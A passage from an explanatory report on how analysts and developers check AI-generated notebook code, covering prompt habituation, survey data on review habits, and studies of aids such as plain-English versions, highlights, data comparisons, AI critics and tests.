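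Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In an online experiment, people who had become used to a frequent non-security notification gave less attention to a security warning they saw only once. The researchers attributed this to the messages' resemblance rather than to tiredness, and the effect was larger when the two looked more alike. An analyst who has spent the morning clicking "Allow" for file reads may therefore give little attention to her first deletion prompt if it appears in the same box with the same buttons.

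The experiments on warnings make habituation a good explanation for the testers' decline, but not the only one. People who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so those who reached it may have been less careful all along. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, still lists less careful review later in a session as a hypothesis to test.

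If the decline is real, the catch rate d in the cost model depends on how many prompts came before. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 percent of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. If a harmful action is equally likely to come at any point, she catches 17 percent of them in a session of 50 prompts but only 8 percent in a session of 200. Each prompt for a harmless action therefore takes a second or two to dismiss and makes her slightly less likely to catch a harmful action later.

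### What developers say about their own checking

Surveys can ask about reading that logs don't record, but people may overstate how careful they are. The most widely circulated figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, the company surveyed 1,149 people online, mostly software engineers, all of whom had used AI in their work within the past year. Of these, 96 percent said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48 percent said they always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

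Both numbers depend heavily on the wording. Respondents rated their agreement with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" on a five-point scale. Four percent chose "completely agree", and the other 96 percent include people who somewhat agreed. For the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 48 percent completely agreed and another 27 percent appear to have chosen "somewhat agree". Somewhat agreeing that you always do something is ambiguous, but those people presumably check their code most of the time. If so, about three-quarters of developers say they usually check.

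Checking could mean reading the code, running it or waiting for automatic tests to pass. Developers also normally run code before committing it, so someone could truthfully say they check everything before committing without ever reading a line before running it. Sonar also sells a code-checking product, which a chapter of its report presents as "the essential verification layer for AI code". That doesn't make the survey answers false, but it helps explain why the report doesn't lead with the finding that most developers usually check.

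Of the 16 agent users recruited to test a new permission system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because people could also keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The 16 users' answers fit that warning, though the group is very small.

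Even an accurate answer would show only who reads the code, not whether they would notice a problem. Anthropic didn't ask its testers whether they had read the dangerous command, so some of the 910 who approved it may have read it and seen nothing wrong.

### From merging a change to running a cell

The pull-request figures are a poor guide to how many cells the analyst reads before running them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, another employee reviewed the change, and the system recorded the review. The analyst may be working alone, and if she runs a cell unread, no one else will know. But she asked for the chart because she needs the answer, so she has a reason to look that a reviewer with forty changes waiting doesn't have. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

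An analyst who runs a generated cell without reading it may be running code that no one has checked, whereas a colleague who approves a pull request without reading it skips only a second check, since the author has usually run the code.

The pressure to review too much code probably does carry over to notebooks, since an agent can easily write more cells than the analyst has time to read. The company's engineers responded by approving more changes without comment and leaving more of the reviewing to AI. The analyst can do much the same in a notebook by clicking "Allow" or relying on the classifier.

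Permission prompts are better evidence about running a cell, especially about damage, because they come before the action. But the figures come from people using a coding agent, and the planted commands were dangerous. We can infer almost nothing from the 13.6 percent figure about how many testers would have noticed a chart that dropped the year. Insert-only tools also have no permission prompts, and although an analyst could get just as used to pressing Shift-Enter as to approving prompts, the warning experiments didn't test that.

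*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends treating code review and action approval as separate checks, and found that only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did. A colleague might read every line of the analyst's finished notebook and not learn that the agent had deleted a file in a cell that it later removed.

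## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

A reviewer might catch more errors if she had something easier to check than the code. Researchers have tried giving people a plain-English version of the code, smaller steps, highlights on doubtful passages, a comparison of the data before and after, criticism from a second model, and tests. Nearly all of this work targets false results and does little to help reviewers prevent damage. Few of the studies measured how many errors people caught, and several relied on users' opinions of the tool.

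### A plain-English version with questions

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, report the largest gain. Their system, published in July 2026, builds on literate programming, the older idea that programmers should write programs for people to read. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes Python code for the request.
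2. A translator turns the code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules.
3. A model links the requirements in the request to lines of the English version and looks for seven kinds of mismatch, such as a missing step or a choice that the request left open.
4. The person sees the suspicious lines with a question about each. She can take the suggested fix, keep the line or write a comment, and the system changes the code to match.
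5. A model checks the library calls, and an automatic checker searches for inputs that break the rules she has confirmed, for example that a sorted list must contain the same items as the original.

The fixed rules matter because a model's summary can be incomplete or wrong, like the comment that misled a participant in the live-display experiment. But the rules can't describe everything, so a model writes short descriptions of library calls. Their wording can determine whether the reader notices a fault. For example, the analyst would have a better chance of noticing the missing year in her sales chart if the description were "take the month number, 1 to 12" rather than "take the month".

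The third step could help her more, because the system might prompt her to say whether January 2024 and January 2025 should share a bar. She can answer without knowing Python.

Yuan and colleagues first checked whether bugs are visible in the English version of the code. They collected bugs from two models on 148 difficult tasks, and two experienced programmers judged each one. In the English version, 156 of 191 bugs were visible for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 for Claude Opus 4.7. Between 44 and 47 percent of the visible bugs came from requests that left something unsaid, which is a good argument for asking clarifying questions. But the programmers also had the error message and the tests, so they knew that something was wrong and roughly what. An ordinary reader might still miss these bugs. The bugs that weren't visible included side effects of library calls, so the English version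 is less reliable for spotting damage the code could do.

With the full system, the share of programs that passed all the checks in two benchmarks rose from between 28.7 and 73.2 percent to between 65.4 and 93.5 percent, depending on the model and the tasks. However, a language model with access to a correct program played the user, and it only had to answer questions. The figures therefore show how well the system can work when the user knows exactly what the code should do. An analyst may not know this, for example if they haven't thought about whether to include refunded orders.

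The study with real users had eight people, four professional programmers and four with little programming experience. Each person used the system for two tasks, for 16 attempts in all, and three rival methods for six other tasks. Their final success rate fell between the simulated results for the two models. They rated the system highest for finding problems and understanding the code. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose only tasks on which the first version of the code had failed, so nobody had to recognise that a program was already correct.

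The main cost is the number of questions:

| | General programming tasks | Finance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task with GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 86.1 |
| Questions per task with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| Questions that led to a code change, GPT-5.4 | 66% | 55% |
| Questions that led to a code change, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64% | 55% |

If each answer took 20 seconds (an invented figure), answering GPT-5.4's questions would take about three minutes for a general task and about 29 minutes for a finance task. Fewer questions would be quicker, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4's longer list of questions exposed more mismatches. The real users noticed the delay most on short tasks, which is a drawback for notebook cells.

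The questions also can't cover what nobody has mentioned. One benchmark task asked for a record of deleted files, but its hidden test required a particular Python logging tool that wasn't in the request. That is arguably a bad test, but analysts also leave things out of their requests. If an analyst's company reports refunds separately and neither the request nor the code refers to refunds, the model has no mention of them to link and may never generate a question about them.

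### Editing the assumptions step by step

A simpler approach is to show people the AI's assumptions before it writes code. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two tools that do this. One works in small steps, each showing assumptions the user can edit, then code and a result. The other shows all the assumptions about the data first, then a plan for the whole analysis, then the code. The researchers compared both with a chat-style tool that listed its assumptions but solved the whole task at once and didn't let users edit the list.

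With the step-by-step tool, the analyst might see "group the orders by month number" and change it to "group the orders by year and month" before any code exists.

Eighteen experienced Python users each did six tasks, two per tool. The researchers altered the data so that every task had two complications, and the AI solved none of the tasks unaided in ten trial runs per tool. One task was the Nivea question from the earlier study by Gu and colleagues. Participants knew they were supposed to find the AI's mistakes. If someone said a task was finished but an error remained, the researcher pointed it out and let them continue.

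| Out of 36 attempts with each tool | Chat-style | Whole plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared finished with an error remaining | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A real drop from 13 to 8 would be useful, but the difference between the tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). The total is more informative, since people thought they had finished when they hadn't in 31 of 108 attempts (29 percent), even with a warning and plenty of Python experience.

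Participants felt more in control with the two new tools and found checking easier. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". The tools may help with this, but feeling in control doesn't show that participants caught more errors. Another participant felt less need to check the final result after inspecting every step. This could lead reviewers to miss errors that appear only when the steps are combined, as when two separate cells both raise the prices. The business users in Virk and Liu's second survey also seemed to benefit from separate steps, but only on one flaw.

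If someone changed an early step, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded their later edits, so some people avoided going back. In all three tools, the code ran as soon as the AI had written it, so reading the code couldn't prevent damage from running it.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlights take less effort than questions or steps, because the reviewer only has to look at the highlighted code. A language model writes code in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The obvious method is to highlight the tokens with low probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to change.

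An unlikely token is often correct. A variable can have many good names, for example, so the model gives each one a low probability. A model can also give a wrong token a high probability. Python programmers routinely use `dt.month` to get a month from a date, so the model would probably have rated it as likely, and the missing year would have gone unmarked.

Thirty employees of a large technology company each had up to ten minutes to fix the code for three small programming puzzles. Codex, a 2022 model, had written the code, and its solution to every puzzle contained errors. Each person worked once without highlights and once with each kind of highlight.

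| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Tokens the model considered unlikely | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Tokens programmers were likely to change | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

People were significantly faster with the second kind of highlight than with the first. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.145), although the accuracy ranking was the same for all three puzzles.

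To make the better highlights, the researchers asked other programmers to repair the same code, then marked the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. The highlights therefore came close to showing reviewers where the code needed to change. An ordinary tool wouldn't have these repairs for a new notebook cell, so it would have to predict the changes.

Even good highlights could cause overreliance. In one puzzle, deleting a single highlighted zero made the program pass every test, but it would still fail in a rare case. Three of the nine people with the better highlights submitted that fix, compared with two of the 11 without highlights. The three also submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average against 7.5. With so few people, this is only a hint. A more basic limit is that a tool can't highlight a missing line, and Virk and Liu's marketers found missing steps hardest to notice.

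### Comparing the data before and after

A tool that compares the data before and after a cell could have shown the extra row from the duplicate customer in the earlier join. Better ways of reading code wouldn't have exposed the duplicate.

*Diff in the Loop* (Wang, Epperson and colleagues, 2022) proposed making comparisons between versions a core part of exploring data. The researchers tried this with 16 professional data scientists and report that it helped the participants' understanding. *Loops* (Eckelt, Gadhave and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows how code, tables and charts differ between versions of a notebook. *NoteFlow* (2025) points out that such tools compare versions of a notebook, but an analyst also needs to follow the data within one analysis. In the later version, *NoteFlow* (2026), charts appear after each cell, and the analyst can pick one to trace how that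 aspect of the data changes through the notebook.

Comparing code alone won't reveal that the analyst ran the price-rise cell twice, because the code is the same after both runs. *Enhancing Computational Notebooks with Code+Data Space Versioning* (2025) describes Kishuboard, which compares both the code and the variables in two saved states of a notebook. It records when each variable last changed, so it can list the differences without reloading the values. For the second run, it should report a change to `products` but none to the code, which ought to make her suspicious.

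These tools work in notebooks, but there is little evidence on whether they help people catch errors. Eckelt and colleagues rely on two example analyses and user feedback. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024), which discusses Loops, mentions interviews with four notebook users and notes that the tool shows what changed but not why a result got better or worse. An analyst would still have to realise that an extra row is a problem. If a comparison appears after every cell and nearly always shows something harmless, she may stop looking at it, as people do with security warnings.

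A comparison also wouldn't help reviewers much with the sales chart. It would show a new column of the numbers 1 to 12, which is what most people expect a month column to contain.

### Criticism from another model

An AI critic reads code and writes comments on what might be wrong with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's best-known experiment with one. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote suspicious passages and explain the problem with each. In one example, ChatGPT had written code to restrict access to a single folder, a security task from Perry's experiment. CriticGPT wrote that someone could bypass the check with a folder whose name began the same way.

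To create test cases, OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each example. The researchers think they caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries well.

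Other contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, change or delete them and add their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People often deleted comments but added them less often, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering the model's list. Filtering is useful, but it doesn't use what only the person who made the request knows. A critic model that interprets "plot sales by month" the same way as the assistant did won't flag a chart with twelve bars, and an analyst who only sorts through its comments may not think of the year either.

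CriticGPT's main drawback was false alarms. It invented bugs at a rate the researchers call "quite high", and the settings that caught more bugs also produced more false alarms. The code in the study was short, and planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they very likely find more bugs, but whether they help people review better is less clear. In the controlled study mentioned earlier, expert developers given an AI-written review found no more high-severity problems than those without one. The most recent figures on false alarms come from Yuan and colleagues, who found that 34 to 45 percent of model-written questions led to no code change. Some of these questions were still useful, since confirming a doubtful choice has some value.

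As with human reviewers, false alarms would probably make up a larger share in everyday work, where more of the code is correct. Suppose a critic objects to 80 percent of faulty cells and 10 percent of correct ones (again, invented figures):

| Faulty cells in 1,000 | Objections to faulty cells | Objections to correct cells | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
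| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The critic is equally good in both rows, but in the second row, an analyst who checks every objection will find nothing wrong six times out of seven. In the benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues used, between 27 and 71 percent of the original programs were wrong, which is closer to the first row.

### Tests, and who supplies the right answer

A test runs the code on a small example and compares the result with an expected answer. Two orders are enough to expose the fault in the sales chart:

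```python
trial = pd.DataFrame({
    "order_date": pd.to_datetime(["2024-01-15", "2025-01-15"]),
    "amount": [100, 100]})
```

The assistant's code draws one bar of 200 for this table, but the analyst wants two bars of 100. If a tool showed her the two orders and asked whether they should make one bar, she could say no without reading any code. TiCoder, a rival method in the study by Yuan and colleagues, works roughly like this. It generates possible tests, asks users to accept or reject them, and uses the answers to infer what they meant and improve the code.

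However, a confirmed test covers only its own example. If both orders were from 2024, the faulty code would pass. Yuan and colleagues add that examples can be hard to judge in data science, where the output is often a statistic with no obvious right value. Their system produced more correct programs than TiCoder on the general programming tasks, and their eight users found it less work, but the team that built the system also ran the comparison.

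*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, September 2026) shows why letting the model write both the tests and the expected answers, though easier, often fails. It distinguishes between triggering a fault, where the test makes the faulty program give a different result from a correct one, and detecting it, where the test also reports that the result is wrong. The two-order table triggers the fault in the sales chart, but a model working from the faulty code may treat one bar as correct and write `assert len(monthly) == 1`. The test then passes, which gives the analyst a reason to trust a wrong chart.

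The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models and had a model write tests for them. They then picked sets of tests by three standard measures of thoroughness: whether the tests run every line, follow every branch, and detect small deliberate changes to the program. On average, the sets triggered 32 to 39 percent of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only about 1 to 2 percent.

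The detection rate doesn't apply to generated code in general, because the researchers selected for hard faults. From 73,785 faulty programs, they discarded 59 percent as too easy to expose, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model. Many of the programs also came from deliberately vague or incomplete requests. Generated tests would do better on an ordinary mix of bugs. But an analyst is most likely to notice the easy bugs anyway, and the gap between triggering a bug and detecting it would still be a problem for the harder ones.

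Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average when the faulty code was hidden and the model had to work out the expected answer from only the request and the test's input. In the best case, it rose from 1 to 29 percent. Tests chosen for detecting deliberate changes improved, but results for the other two measures didn't change. This is odd, because a better expected answer should help any test that triggers a fault.

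Even with the code hidden, a model lacks the information that the request left out. If it interprets "by month" as twelve bars, it will predict one bar for the two orders. The person who asked for the chart knows best what she meant, so the most promising approach is for the model to generate the example and for her to say what the output should be. That takes her a few seconds with two orders, but it would be much harder if the code fitted a statistical model.

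### What suits a notebook cell

| Aid | When it can help | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-English version with questions | Before the code runs | Its own interface, with programming and finance tasks |
| Editable steps | Before the AI writes the code, and after each step runs | A notebook-like tool, with questions written for notebooks |
| Highlights | Before the code runs | A code editor, with programming puzzles |
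| Data comparison | After the code runs | Notebooks, with little evidence on errors caught |
| AI critic | Before the code runs | Short pieces of generated code |
| Tests with confirmed answers | During a trial run on made-up data | Programming and finance tasks |

The data comparisons are the only aids tested in real notebooks, and those studies provide little evidence about errors. The editable steps have had the closest thing to a proper test for this kind of work, and they didn't clearly improve the results.

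For a short cell, the analyst probably doesn't need a full system. GPT-5.4 produced about one question for every four or five lines of general code, so that would be two or three for a ten-line cell. She can get something similar by asking the assistant to list the choices her request left open before it writes any code. If the list includes the year, she can avoid the twelve-bar chart with one extra message. Nobody seems to have tested this informal version, and the assistant may omit the important choice.

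An AI critic is also easy to try, because she can paste the cell into a separate chat before running it. A narrow question, such as which files or tables the cell changes, should produce fewer false alarms than an open request to find problems, and it targets the errors she can't fix afterwards. Data comparisons suit joins and other steps that reshape a table. Highlights are the hardest to recommend, because the version that seemed to help relied on fixes other people had already made to the same code. None of the experiments on these aids measured whether people stopped a harmful cell from running.
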